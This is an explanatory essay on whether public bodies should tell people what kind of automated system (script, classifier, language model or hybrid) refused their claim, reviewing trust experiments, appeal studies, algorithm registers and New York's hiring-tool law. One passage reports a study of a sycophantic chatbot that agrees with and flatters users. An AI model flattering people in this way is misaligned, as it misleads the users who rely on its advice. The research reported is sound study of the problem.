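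*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) examines trust in people and firms that disclose using AI in their work. According to a university news article, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust fell in all of them. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when an advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

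Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had only used AI for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell when disclosure was mandatory and when the audience already knew about the AI. But it fell even further when someone else exposed the use of AI, so an organisation that keeps quiet risks a greater loss of trust if it is found out.

Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust by legitimacy, meaning whether someone seems to follow the accepted rules of their role. Students, for example, expect the professor to do the grading. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently readin Schilke & Reimann (2025) on “The transparency dilemma”*, quotes their argument that people trust a person who uses AI even less than an AI that does the same task alone. If they are right, a tenant who expects a caseworker to read the file might think less of the housing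 office after learning that AI was involved, whatever the tenant thinks of the AI.

Naming the kind of system might reduce this loss in some cases. A professor who uses a script to mark multiple-choice answers against a key probably loses little trust, while one who has a language model grade essays may lose a lot. If both disclose only that they used "AI", the first could lose trust over something students wouldn't mind. This favours disclosing the type of system, but Schilke and Reimann's results concern AI, so they don't show how people would react to a disclosed script.

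Disclosure doesn't always reduce trust or influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read arguments about US policy proposals with an AI label, a human label or no label. The AI label didn't make the arguments less persuasive, but it described the source as an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", which is more flattering than most notices would be. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one on news articles that journalists had written with varying amounts of help from AI. Only some disclosures reduced trust. About two thirds of participants preferred the detailed version, and most of the others wanted a single line with more detail on demand.

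The outcome of a decision may matter more to the people it affects than what they are told about the system. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) gave 929 participants scenarios in which an AI distributed resources. They varied whether the outcome was favourable and whether participants received little, a balanced amount or a great deal of information about the process. A favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of trust, perceived fairness, acceptance and willingness to use the AI. The researchers had expected the balanced amount of information to work best, on the theory that too much detail overwhelms people. They found evidence against any overall effect of transparency, though its effect varied with the type of task.

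A tenant who gets the allowance may therefore be happy with the system, and one who is refused may distrust it, whatever the letter calls it. However, Esch and colleagues varied how much people learned about the process, not what the AI was called, so the name could still affect trust among people who were refused. Misplaced trust would do the most harm to those people, because they have a refusal to challenge.

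### Who chooses the word

An office that wants tenants to accept its refusals has a reason to choose the most reassuring true name for its system. Langer and colleagues point out that terminology can be used strategically, and wonder whether the European Commission's "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" would have attracted as much attention as guidelines for "trustworthy computer programs". In *The end of algorithm aversion*, Chacon (2024) recommends using more human-like terms so that people will accept algorithms more readily. Chacon reports that the share of positive posts on X exceeded the share of negative ones by 15 percentage points for "algorithms", 42 for "artificial intelligence" and 54 for "machine learning".

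This advice might backfire for the housing office. In the vignette about evaluating staff, people rated "artificial intelligence" below "algorithm", even though "artificial intelligence" does better on social media. People can be enthusiastic about AI in general and still not want it to judge them. But the office could test the wording itself. It could send half its refusals with "statistical model" and half with "AI system", count the appeals, and keep whichever wording brought fewer. A rule that only required accuracy wouldn't prevent this, because both letters would be true.

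Laws that prescribe the wording limit the choice of name. In Colorado's sample letters, the housing classifier would be called "an automated system", while under the EU's AI Act, if it is covered, it would be called a "high-risk AI system". Langer and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between "automated system" and "artificial intelligence" for either job. They didn't test "high-risk", which seems more likely to alarm people than either name.

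Not every change in trust caused by a name is an error. Participants in the vignette experiment knew almost nothing about the system except its name. Someone who read "robot" may have imagined a different machine from someone who read "statistical model", and each may have judged sensibly what they imagined. In real decisions, knowing the kind of system can help people judge how far to trust it. For example, a tenant is right to trust a script more than a language model to apply an income limit consistently, so a label identifying which one the office used would help.

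The objection to type labels is stronger when several accurate names fit one system, as with the housing classifier. The classifier refuses the same people whether the office calls it a statistical model or AI, so if tenants trust it more under one name, the difference can't be due to how reliable it is.

### Would facts about reliability help?

Langer and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a system's name might have less effect if participants also learned how the system was developed, or that it had made accurate predictions in 95% of test cases. The hope is that such information would produce calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is.

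To show that a label improves calibration, meaning how well people's trust matches a system's reliability, an experiment has to vary the reliability as well as the label. Suppose one tool is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and people without a label follow each of them 70% of the time. If people with a label follow both tools 80% of the time, the label has increased trust but not improved calibration. If they instead follow the better tool 85% of the time and the worse one 55%, the label has improved calibration.

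Chacon and colleagues' studies of the "learning" label came close to this design. Once the advice passed a certain level of accuracy, further gains in accuracy increased people's use of the algorithm more with the label than without it. This is some evidence that a label can make people more responsive to accuracy. But the label also increased use in general, and it suggested that the algorithm would improve instead of giving a measured error rate. Participants could also choose whether to take the advice, a choice people usually don't have when a system makes a decision about them.

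*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with users and flatter them. A label saying only that it was AI had no significant effect on how participants saw it. Labels that warned about its sycophancy or the possible impact on users lowered trust by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and had little effect on how far its advice influenced people.

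Other work is more encouraging. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* reviews earlier research in which information about a system's accuracy could increase people's reliance on it, and signs of uncertainty could reduce that reliance. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability* (2025) set out to test whether users' trust would become more appropriate if they saw several answers to the same prompt, and so could see how consistent the model was. The housing office could similarly tell the applicant that the system recommended refusal in seven runs out of ten and payment in the other three.

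In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of labels that report an AI model's performance, some interviewees worried that ordinary users would find the metrics overwhelming or uninteresting. A sentence such as "Out of every 100 claims with this score, about 38 turn out to be sound" would be easier to understand than such metrics, and equally informative whether the office called the system a statistical model or AI. But none of these studies shows that adding such a sentence to a label naming the type of system helps people who have been refused something judge more accurately how far to trust the system.

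An office could choose a flattering number as easily as a flattering name. If 5% of claims are suspect, a system that never flags any claim is right 95% of the time. A system that flags 5% of claims and is wrong about half of them is also right 95% of the time, because it misses as many suspect claims as it wrongly flags. A refused applicant who reads "95% accurate" would probably assume that the refusal was almost certainly correct, when there was only a one in two chance that it was.

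## Does knowing the kind of system help people challenge a decision?

To get a refusal overturned, a tenant has to suspect a mistake, decide that objecting is worth the trouble, find grounds for an objection, get evidence and reach somebody with the power to overrule the decision. A legal-aid adviser may help, and an appeal body or a journalist may look at the same decision later. The name of the system could help the adviser even if it is useless to the tenant.

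### Suspecting a mistake and deciding to object

Some legal scholars have worried that people will be less willing to challenge an algorithm's decision because they can't tell who is responsible for it. Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested this with 5,000 US adults in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a study for the research organisation RAND. Participants read two stories. In one, an employer rejected a well-qualified job applicant. In the other, a state agency suspected fraud and denied unemployment benefits to someone who was entitled to them. For each story, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a version in which either an AI algorithm or people made the decision, then asked what they would do in that situation.

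The table covers only participants who thought the process unfair. They rated each action separately, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Likely action | Benefits, people decided | Benefits, AI decided | Job, people decided | Job, AI decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complain or appeal | 79.8% | 87.2% | 46.0% | 48.5% |
| Join a class action | 55.8% | 61.1% | 41.7% | 48.0% |
| Sue | 41.0% | 43.4% | 27.5% | 24.6% |
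| Do nothing | 32.6% | 23.8% | 56.7% | 56.5% |

Where the differences were statistically significant, participants were slightly more willing to challenge a decision made by AI than one made by a human. The table understates this difference because it leaves out participants who thought the process was fair. In the benefits story, 70% of readers of the AI version thought the process was unfair, compared with 41.5% of readers of the human version. So about 61% of all readers of the AI version both thought the process was unfair and expected to complain or appeal, compared with about 33% for the human version.

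The gap between the two stories is even larger, with participants nearly 40 percentage points more likely to complain about the AI's benefits decision than about its hiring decision. Jobs and benefits differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the benefits story made clear that the claimant was entitled to the money. Real claimants aren't told this when they are refused. Telling them the kind of system wouldn't give them this information either, but telling a tenant "Your income in March was 2,080" might remind them of the back payment.

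RAND's experiment compared software only with people. The algorithm in the benefits story learned from past fraud, and no version used fixed rules. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) compared different kinds of software in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They first interviewed 21 people who let property to tourists about Amsterdam's proposed system for finding illegal holiday rentals. Twenty of them judged the decision-maker's integrity by the basis for the decision. They wanted to know which rule they had broken, and one asked how a small flat and a neighbour's complaint could prove anything.

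The researchers therefore expected people to see more integrity in a rule-based system than in one that calculated a probability. They tested this on 223 people, who each read about a city using one of the two systems, and found no significant difference. An exploratory analysis found tentative evidence that the effect of the kind of model might depend on whether the data came from a public registry or camera footage.

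Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing type disclosure, and it gives the idea little support. But the sample was sized to detect medium effects, so the experiment could have missed a small one. The researchers also asked participants for their opinions about somebody else's warning letter, and didn't ask whether they would contest it. Participants saw a worked example as well as a label, because some interviewees hadn't understood the technical terms until they were shown an example.

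Who built a system may affect whom people blame. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by staff. They held the bodies more responsible when the bodies had developed the algorithm themselves than when an outside developer had. A housing office that names its supplier in a refusal letter might therefore deflect some of the blame, even though the office itself refused the claim.

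### Finding a ground

According to an article in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine, it is often unclear whether a person may contest the data, the process the algorithm followed, or the use of an algorithm at all.

A tenant can dispute the data without knowing what kind of system used it. The tenant whose building the city renumbered, for example, only needs to see the entry and send proof. To dispute the process, a tenant needs to know how the system treated the data, which a good explanation would include. For instance, the system may have counted back payments in the month they arrived.

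Knowing the kind of system matters much more when a person disputes the use of the system, because the objection can be to that kind of system. The EU Court of Justice and France's Constitutional Council have both restricted the use of systems that change their own criteria, but a person can't rely on those rulings without some reason to think that the system does this. Similarly, a tenant who believes that the office used a fixed rule to refuse the claim has no reason to argue that an office shouldn't refuse people based on a single run of a language model.

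Most people who challenge a decision will start from the reason given in the letter. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested different levels of reasoning on 4,250 people in Germany. Each participant read about three people whom the authorities had turned down: an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer to a sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student who applied for a master's degree. The letters either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. They gave one of five levels of reasoning, from none to an account of the individual case.

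Participants rated fairness from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the rating compared with a letter that gave no reason, after adjusting for the story and for participants' characteristics.

| Reason in the letter | Automated decision | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| A mention of the "applicable regulations" | +0.30 | +0.39 |
| The general criteria | +0.48 | +0.34 |
| The criteria, and what would have changed the result | +1.10 | +0.74 |
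| The criteria, and why they led to this result | +1.22 | +0.82 |

When people got no reason or only a general one, they rated automated decisions more than 0.47 points below human ones. Individual reasons cut that gap to about 0.2. The remaining gap varied by story, and in the asylum and university cases it was no longer statistically significant. Henning and Langenbach deliberately didn't vary the type of algorithm, because they wanted to study automation as such. They note that real systems for such decisions range from fixed to adaptive algorithms.

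The daycare letter shows that a reason can help someone challenge a decision without naming the system. One version told the mother that the centres she had chosen had no free place. She could ring them to check this, regardless of whether a script or a language model had matched children to places. Another version told her that she might have received an offer if she had considered centres further away. That helps her apply again but gives her less to dispute.

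A fairness rating doesn't measure how well someone could challenge the decision, though. Mentioning "applicable regulations" gave people no usable information, yet it made both automated and human decisions seem fairer. When an official had rejected the student, participants rated the decision fairer with that phrase than with the actual admission criteria. A persuasive reason can save people a pointless appeal if the refusal is correct, but if the refusal is wrong, they may give up a case they would have won. An office's language model could write persuasive reasons for both correct and wrong refusals.

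### Asking for the right evidence

An adviser who suspects a mistake needs the office's records, and the useful ones depend on the system. For the housing claim, the requests might look like this:

| System | What to ask for | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Script | The text of the rule, the version in force that day and the figures entered | The rule conflicts with the regulation, or a figure is wrong |
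| Classifier | The facts used, their weights, the cutoff, a description of the past claims and the error rate at this score | A fact is wrong or irrelevant in law, or the score is weak evidence |
| Language model | The instruction, the exact file, the model version, the settings, the logs and several reruns | The model misread the file, or the result changes from run to run |
| Hybrid | All of these, plus what each part passed to the next | An early misreading decided the result |

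*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) makes 17 recommendations for US government systems, following a workshop with officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates. It calls for binding federal standards that would build on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the recommendations don't depend on it.

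Several of Landau and colleagues' recommendations would help at the steps above. Agencies should tell the public before they adopt a system, and tell individuals enough to know what they must present to contest a decision. Legal criteria should override what the software measures. If the law requires "medical necessity", for example, a patient must be able to put forward relevant facts that the system ignored. Contractors should have to build ways to challenge decisions into their systems, and shouldn't be able to block a challenge by claiming trade secrecy. Landau and colleagues would apply similar requirements to states that run federal programmes and to private systems, such as credit scores, that the government uses.

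Landau and colleagues also recommend that agencies involve affected people and their lawyers throughout, test the ways of contesting a decision on real cases before release, and make appeals usable for people with little money or education. Agencies should begin with low-risk systems and share what they learn. The recommendations also include more research, and more expertise and training for officials, including the judges who hear appeals.

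They describe the recommendations as "deliberately agnostic" about technology, because many government systems will still use simple techniques in ten years' time. But some of the recommendations do depend on the technique used. Where a decision could harm someone, designers must choose a technique that the person or their representative can understand. Agencies should always consider not using an advanced technique at all, and must be able to abandon one that proves too hard to contest. According to a footnote, some AI techniques may be incompatible with contestability and, depending on the context, agencies shouldn't use them. The housing office's script would easily meet these requirements, its two-fact classifier probably would, and its language model might not.

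How hard it is to meet their demand for reproducibility also depends on the technique. When someone challenges a decision, the system must be able to give the same output for the same input, so agencies must keep old versions and model parameters. For a script or a conventional classifier, this mostly takes good record-keeping. A language model also needs special software or settings, and an office that rents one may lose access when the supplier retires that version.

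Reproducing a language model's refusal can confirm that the record is genuine, but it doesn't show how easily the result could have been different. If the office has set the system to always give the same output for the same input, 100 reruns will give 100 identical refusals, even if a slightly different wording of the file would have led to payment. The adviser should therefore ask for one exact reproduction, and then for runs that vary the wording or allow the usual randomness.

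An adviser also needs enough reruns to see whether the model's answer varies. If the model recommends refusal with probability $p$ on each independent run, the chance that $n$ reruns all recommend refusal is $p^n$. For the tenant's file, where $p$ is 0.7, three reruns would all recommend refusal about 34% of the time ($0.7^3 = 0.343$), and ten would do so about 3% of the time. If $p$ were 0.95, ten reruns would all recommend refusal about 60% of the time, and the adviser would need 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one different answer. An adviser who doesn't know that the office used a language model is unlikely to ask for reruns.

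Knowing the kind of system in advance helps advisers when the time to appeal is short. With enough time, they could send every office the same long list of requests and work out the kind of system from the answers. But suppose tenants have 30 days to appeal and the office takes most of that time to answer a request. The adviser then gets one attempt, and a broad request gives the office more room to send something useless, such as the script that made the final comparison but not the language model's reading of the bank statement.

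### Reaching someone who can change the result

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 267 people read about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. The researchers varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the system and whether Kim could contest the decision. An explanation raised participants' ratings of the information Kim received, and a right to contest raised their ratings of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either.

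Even with a right to contest the decision, people didn't feel that Kim had a real say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's ability to express views at −1.84 without an appeal and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on its form. When asked for comments, 51 of the 134 participants who had seen an explanation wanted to know more about the process or the algorithm itself. So there was some demand for information beyond the reasons for a decision, although 23 of the 134 warned that more information could make the explanation harder to understand.

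The later study of holiday rentals did find that participants thought a system involving a civil servant was more able and more benevolent than a fully automated one. In that scenario, the civil servant evaluated the system's output and made the final decision, whereas at the bank a person stepped in when the system's confidence was low. People may value a human who makes the decision more than one who supervises the system.

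Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that people want a human to hear their appeal because they expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human reviewers. The tenant would have good reason to prefer a human if the reviewer could consider a payslip that the software had ignored.

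How much a reviewer needs to know about the system depends on what the review is for. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) draws ideas from administrative law, where lawyers commonly distinguish between deciding a case afresh and checking whether the original decision was lawful. A reviewer who decides afresh reads the file, applies the income limit, treats the back payment correctly and pays the tenant, so the kind of system hardly matters. A reviewer who only checks whether the system worked properly could uphold a wrong refusal, because the classifier did calculate 0.62 and the language model did recommend refusal. That reviewer needs to know that the classifier can correctly calculate such a score for a valid claim, and that the language model might have recommended approval on another run.

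Appeals also matter to people who may never make one. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Participants repeatedly chose between two AI-assisted systems for issuing visas or parking permits. The systems differed in features including cost, accuracy, the share of the decision left to a human, whether applicants could appeal, and whether members of the public could find out how the algorithm worked. People were more likely to choose a system when it allowed appeals, and also when information about the algorithm was available. More human involvement generally helped, but its effect was small compared with those of cost and accuracy.

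An appeals system can have public approval and still be hard to use. Landau and colleagues note that low-income people find it especially hard to contest benefit decisions, because they often can't afford a lawyer, free legal services are overstretched and an appeal can mean time away from work or from caring for someone. Many of these obstacles have nothing to do with software, so learning that the system was a classifier doesn't help a tenant who can't take a morning off for a hearing. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes research on how marginalised communities in the urban northeastern US and rural South India deal with denials of housing assistance when no algorithm is involved.

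### From one case to many

Knowing the kind of system is more useful to someone looking at hundreds of refusals. If the office uses a script, a journalist who finds one unlawful rule can look for everyone it affected. If it uses a classifier, the journalist needs to compare the people it flags with all applicants, as the Dutch ministry eventually did. If it uses a language model, the best test may be to submit pairs of invented files that differ only in wording. The wrong method could miss the problem. For example, the instructions given to a language model might contain nothing unlawful even if the model treated clumsy letters more harshly.

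Public bodies can publish this information in one place instead of putting it in every letter. Amsterdam publishes a register of its algorithms, and its entry on the proposed rental system covered the type of algorithm, the data, the workflow and the possible harms. Landau and colleagues want public notice so that people can bring systemic challenges before a system has harmed large numbers of individuals.

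Knowing the kind of system could also help an appeal body decide which other refusals the office should reopen after one appeal succeeds. This did not happen when Robodebt recipients won at the tribunal.

### How much does the type add?

On one reading of this evidence, people need little more than reasons and a reachable reviewer to challenge a decision. Individual reasons raised fairness ratings by up to 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, and a right to contest improved people's view of the procedure. Telling people whether a system used rules or probabilities had no detectable effect on perceived integrity. If the tenant gets an accurate reason and a caseworker who will decide the claim afresh, they can win without learning what kind of system refused it.

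On the other reading, these experiments missed the main benefit of knowing the kind of system, which is to help an adviser choose what to request. The participants were ordinary people rating how fair a process seemed, and they didn't request anything. Knowing the kind of system also matters most when the first reading's conditions fail, meaning that the reason given is inaccurate or the reviewer merely confirms the result.

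Both readings can be right about different people. A tenant acting alone who has been given a good reason for the decision probably gains little from also knowing the kind of system. An adviser gains more, especially when the system is a language model, because neither the letter nor the tenant's file would show that seven runs in ten led to refusal.

None of these experiments followed anyone through a real appeal, so they can't show whether disclosing the type of system changes how many people appeal or how many win. An office could find out by changing its letters and comparing the results. Suppose it wrongly refuses 400 people a year, and under the old letters 500 people appeal and 100 of them win. If letters that name the kind of system bring 700 appeals and still only 100 wins, the disclosure has created work without correcting more mistakes. If 500 people still appeal but 180 win, it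 has helped people with good cases. Landau and colleagues already want agencies to monitor the volume and nature of challenges. For this comparison, an agency would also have to record which kind of system made each decision and whether the person had an adviser.

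## How could a duty to name the kind of system be written, and how could it fail?

Some public bodies already publish what kind of system they use, but only once for each tool, not in letters about individual decisions. Their experience is the best available guide to what a legal duty might produce.

### What two public registers contain

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that officials complete for each tool and publish on a government website. It has been mandatory for central government departments since February 2024. By April 2026 they and other public bodies had published 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

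The template in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) has two tiers. Tier 1 is a few sentences for the general public. Tier 2, for journalists, campaigners and other specialists, has a field called "model architecture". The guidance told officials to enter at least the type of model there, such as a random forest classifier or a transformer, the design behind most large language models. If a tool contains several models, officials complete a separate section for each.

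The guidance includes an invented example of a council tool that allocates secondary school places. A neural network estimates each child's travel time, and a second program applies the admissions rules, using the travel times as one input. Tier 2 describes both parts. Tier 1 says only that the algorithm automates the existing admissions criteria, so a parent who read no further would think that fixed rules had placed their child. The example also says that appeals are likely to succeed only if the council applied the criteria incorrectly. This parent might check the rules and never ask whether the neural network had estimated the travel time incorrectly.

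Users can filter the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records* by organisation, stage of use or capability, such as forecasting or computer vision, but not by whether a tool is rule-based, statistical or generative. So an adviser who wants to find every generative tool has to open the records one by one.

The Dutch Algorithm Register is much larger. Its *Dashboard* (2026) counted 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July. It listed 513 affiliated organisations, although some, including the cities of Maastricht and Zwolle, had published nothing. The register sorts its entries by risk, with 41 high-risk AI systems, 653 "impactful" algorithms and 757 others, but these categories don't show which technique a system uses. The "impactful" entries include both a decision tree of business rules that helps the healthcare inspectorate prioritise new care providers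 and a trial of Microsoft Copilot, a generative assistant, in municipal offices.

One-word type labels have existed in the Netherlands. In 2023 the software company Centric offered municipalities ready-made register texts, including one with the line "Type of algorithm: rule-based". The later template in the Ministry of the Interior's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024) has a field for how the algorithm works technically but no separate field for its type. The ministry encouraged organisations to complete every field but noted that no law yet obliged them to.

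The results have been patchy. According to DataGuidance, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported in October 2024 that 70 government organisations were using or had used 433 AI systems, and that only 5% of these were in the register. Not all of them had to be registered, and 167 were still experiments. A letter to parliament in the government's official publications, Officiële Bekendmakingen, gives figures for individual agencies. Customs had published all 48 of its impactful algorithms, while the tax authority had identified 84 and published 35 descriptions. Some entries contain very little. In 2025 the Dutch Algorithm Register listed a high-risk system, then in development, for choosing which bars and restaurants to inspect, with a note that more specific information "will follow".

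Few members of the public seem to read registers. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a study for the Dutch government, interviewed 50 people about the country's algorithm register, but only four of the 43 interviews were with members of the public. The most common request was for fewer empty or badly completed fields. Respondents also wanted it to be easier to search by organisation, because people with a problem often know which office they dealt with but not what its algorithm is called. The Open Government Partnership reports that members of the UK public told the government they might not look up such records themselves but wanted specialists to scrutinise them on their behalf. Published records can be hard even for specialists to scrutinise. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many Australian agencies'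 AI statements were hard to find or uninformative a year after they became mandatory.

### Four designs for the housing office

A law could require the housing office to put a one-word label for the kind of system in every refusal letter. It could instead require the office to answer a few plain questions about how the system behaves, or to send a short notice and give technical details on request. A fourth design would have the office publish the kind of system in a register and leave it out of the letter. The hybrid system passes each claim from a language model to the classifier and then to a script. The table shows what each design might produce if the classifier refused a claim, and if the hybrid did.

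| Design | Classifier | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| One-word label | "Type of system: statistical." | "Type of system: hybrid." |
| Answers about behaviour | "Nobody wrote the criteria by hand. A computer worked them out from past claims. The same form would get the same answer again." | "One program read your bank statement and might read it differently another time. A second compared your claim with past claims. Staff chose the score above which we refuse." |
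| Short notice, details on request | "Software compared your claim with past claims and refused it. You can ask us for the technical record." | "Software read your bank statement, compared your claim with past claims and refused it. You can ask us for the technical record of each step." |
| Register only | The letter contains nothing. The register entry reads: "Logistic regression fitted to past claims." | The letter contains nothing. The register entry reads: "Language model reads statements; logistic regression scores claims; fixed cutoff." |

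Any of these would accompany the reasons for the decision, not replace them.

The label is the cheapest to produce and the easiest to count, so a regulator could quickly find out how many refusals came from statistical systems last year. But the tenant would still have to work out what "statistical" implies, and the European Commission has already decided that naming the technology is not enough for chatbots.

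The second design gives the tenant those implications directly. It asks three questions, and each kind of system gives a different set of answers.

| Question | Script | Classifier | Language model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people write the criteria? | Yes | Only the cutoff | Only the instruction | Only the instruction and the cutoff |
| Did a computer derive criteria from past claims? | No | Yes | Not usually; it learned from general text | Yes |
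| Could the same file get a different answer if run again? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The third question has a loophole, because an office that set its language model to always give the same output for the same input could truthfully answer "no". A better question would be whether the same facts, presented differently, could get a different result. An office using the script would still answer "no".

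In the third design, the technical record would contain most of what an adviser needs. For the hybrid, it would show that the language model had treated the back payment as a jump in income. The weakness of this design is that somebody has to ask for the record. Most people in the Robodebt pilots never made contact, even about a possible debt, and requests for a technical record would presumably be rarer.

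An office has to write a register entry only once, however many claims it refuses. British teams typically took three to five hours to write an ATRS record once they had the information. But a tenant who doesn't know that software was involved has no reason to look for an entry, and the right one may be hard to find, since Amsterdam alone had 69 entries in June 2026. Printing a link to the right entry in each decision letter would cost almost nothing and make the register much more useful.

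### Hybrids and updates

A single label describes a hybrid system poorly. "Hybrid" is accurate but gives the tenant almost no information. If the law let the office label only the last step, the office could write "rule-based" and omit the earlier steps.

A duty could avoid this by applying to every part whose output could have changed the result, which would clearly include the language model in the hybrid. It might read: "For each such part, the notice must state whether people wrote its criteria, whether a computer derived them from past cases, and whether the same facts could produce a different output."

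Deciding which components the duty should cover is difficult. Even software that converts a scanned form into text can change a result if it misreads a figure. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) addresses this example by considering how the tool is used. Departments don't have to record a text-recognition tool that digitises an archive, but they may have to record the same tool if it reads application forms, because it might handle some people's handwriting badly. This seems right, but a housing office could easily end up describing six or seven components. Perhaps the letter should mention only those that affected the claim, and the register should list the others.

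Labels also go out of date. Suppose the office refuses 10,000 claims a year and checks its labels every January. If the supplier adds a language model on 1 March, the office will send about 8,400 letters with the wrong label before the next check. With the register-only design, the same mistake appears in one place, so it is easier to correct, but it misleads everyone who looks there. In July 2026, the Dutch Algorithm Register still contained entries marked "in use" that nobody had changed since May 2024. The systems may not have changed either, but a reader can't tell. A second date showing when someone last confirmed the entry would help.

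Answers about behaviour should stay accurate for longer than technical descriptions. If the supplier refits the classifier on newer claims, the weights change but all three answers remain correct. Adding a language model changes the answers, so the supplier has to warn the office. Colorado already requires developers to notify deployers of material updates. PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reports that UK departments must comply with the ATRS to meet the government's rules on digital spending. That gives officials some power over a supplier when they buy a tool, but a free update two years later involves no new spending. The contract would need to require a warning before each update, and the software could stamp its version on every decision.

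### When the organisation decides whether it is covered

If a duty applies only to some kinds of system, an organisation can escape it by deciding that its own system is a different kind. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, shows how hard such decisions are to check.

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". An employer that uses one must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary, and tell candidates in the city at least ten business days before using it on them. The law applies only to tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. The city's rules narrowed this to systems in which a computer helps to choose the inputs or their weights, which leaves out a points table that a recruiter wrote. Under the rules, a tool is also covered only if its output is the only factor considered, counts for more than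 any other factor, or overrules conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that gives a candidate's score and interview equal weight therefore doesn't have to tell the candidate about the score.

Employers make this assessment themselves and don't have to publish it. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted audit reports, and 13 had posted notices for candidates. The rest may have broken the law, used no such tool, or used one they had decided was not covered. The investigators couldn't tell which, a situation they call "null compliance".

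The New York State Comptroller later audited the city department that enforces the law. The audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls went to the wrong place. The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because candidates who never receive a notice don't know they have anything to complain about.

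Most of the employers posted no notice at all, so better wording wouldn't have solved this problem. A law can do more by requiring some statement about every automated decision. If every refusal letter must answer the three questions, an inspector can see that a letter without answers is unlawful, even without knowing what is inside the software. The office could still give false answers, but it would have to give them in writing.

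Registers could likewise require organisations to explain why they leave something out. When a British department withholds a field from an ATRS record, the government recommends that it write "EXEMPT" and give the reason. New York could require employers to publish a line such as "We use a scoring tool but weight it equally with the interview." An investigator would then know which claim to check. But the British standard covers only tools that use "complex algorithms", and a department might argue that dividing a year's pay by 26, as Robodebt did, isn't complex. Under the guidance, how a tool is used typically matters more than how complex it is, but the department is the first to judge whether its tool is covered.

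Answers to the behavioural questions are also easier to audit than a label. An inspector can run a file ten times, or ask for the past claims that a computer derived the criteria from. But the office and the inspector might agree on every fact about the small housing classifier and still disagree about whether to label it "statistical", "AI" or "rule-based".

### Do people stop reading?

A duty that covers every automated decision would produce a great many notices, and experiments on other kinds of notice suggest that people might stop paying attention to them. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people respond to the same pop-up message repeatedly, then changed the text inside it. Participants who had seen the message many times were only about a third as likely to respond to the change as those who had seen it a few times. Repetition had no such effect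 on two designs that forced people to interact with the important text.

Some people don't read notices even the first time. In *The biggest lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child in exchange for access. Simpler wording may not help much. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Ben-Shahar and Chilton found that standard ways of simplifying a privacy notice had little or no effect on what people understood or how much personal information they shared.

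These results probably overstate the problem for refusal letters. People have to get past a privacy policy to do something else, whereas a tenant who has just lost an allowance wants to know why. Tenants also receive few letters from the housing office, though they may see similar sentences from banks, employers and websites. Legal-aid advisers, who may read hundreds of these letters, are more like the participants who saw the same pop-up repeatedly.

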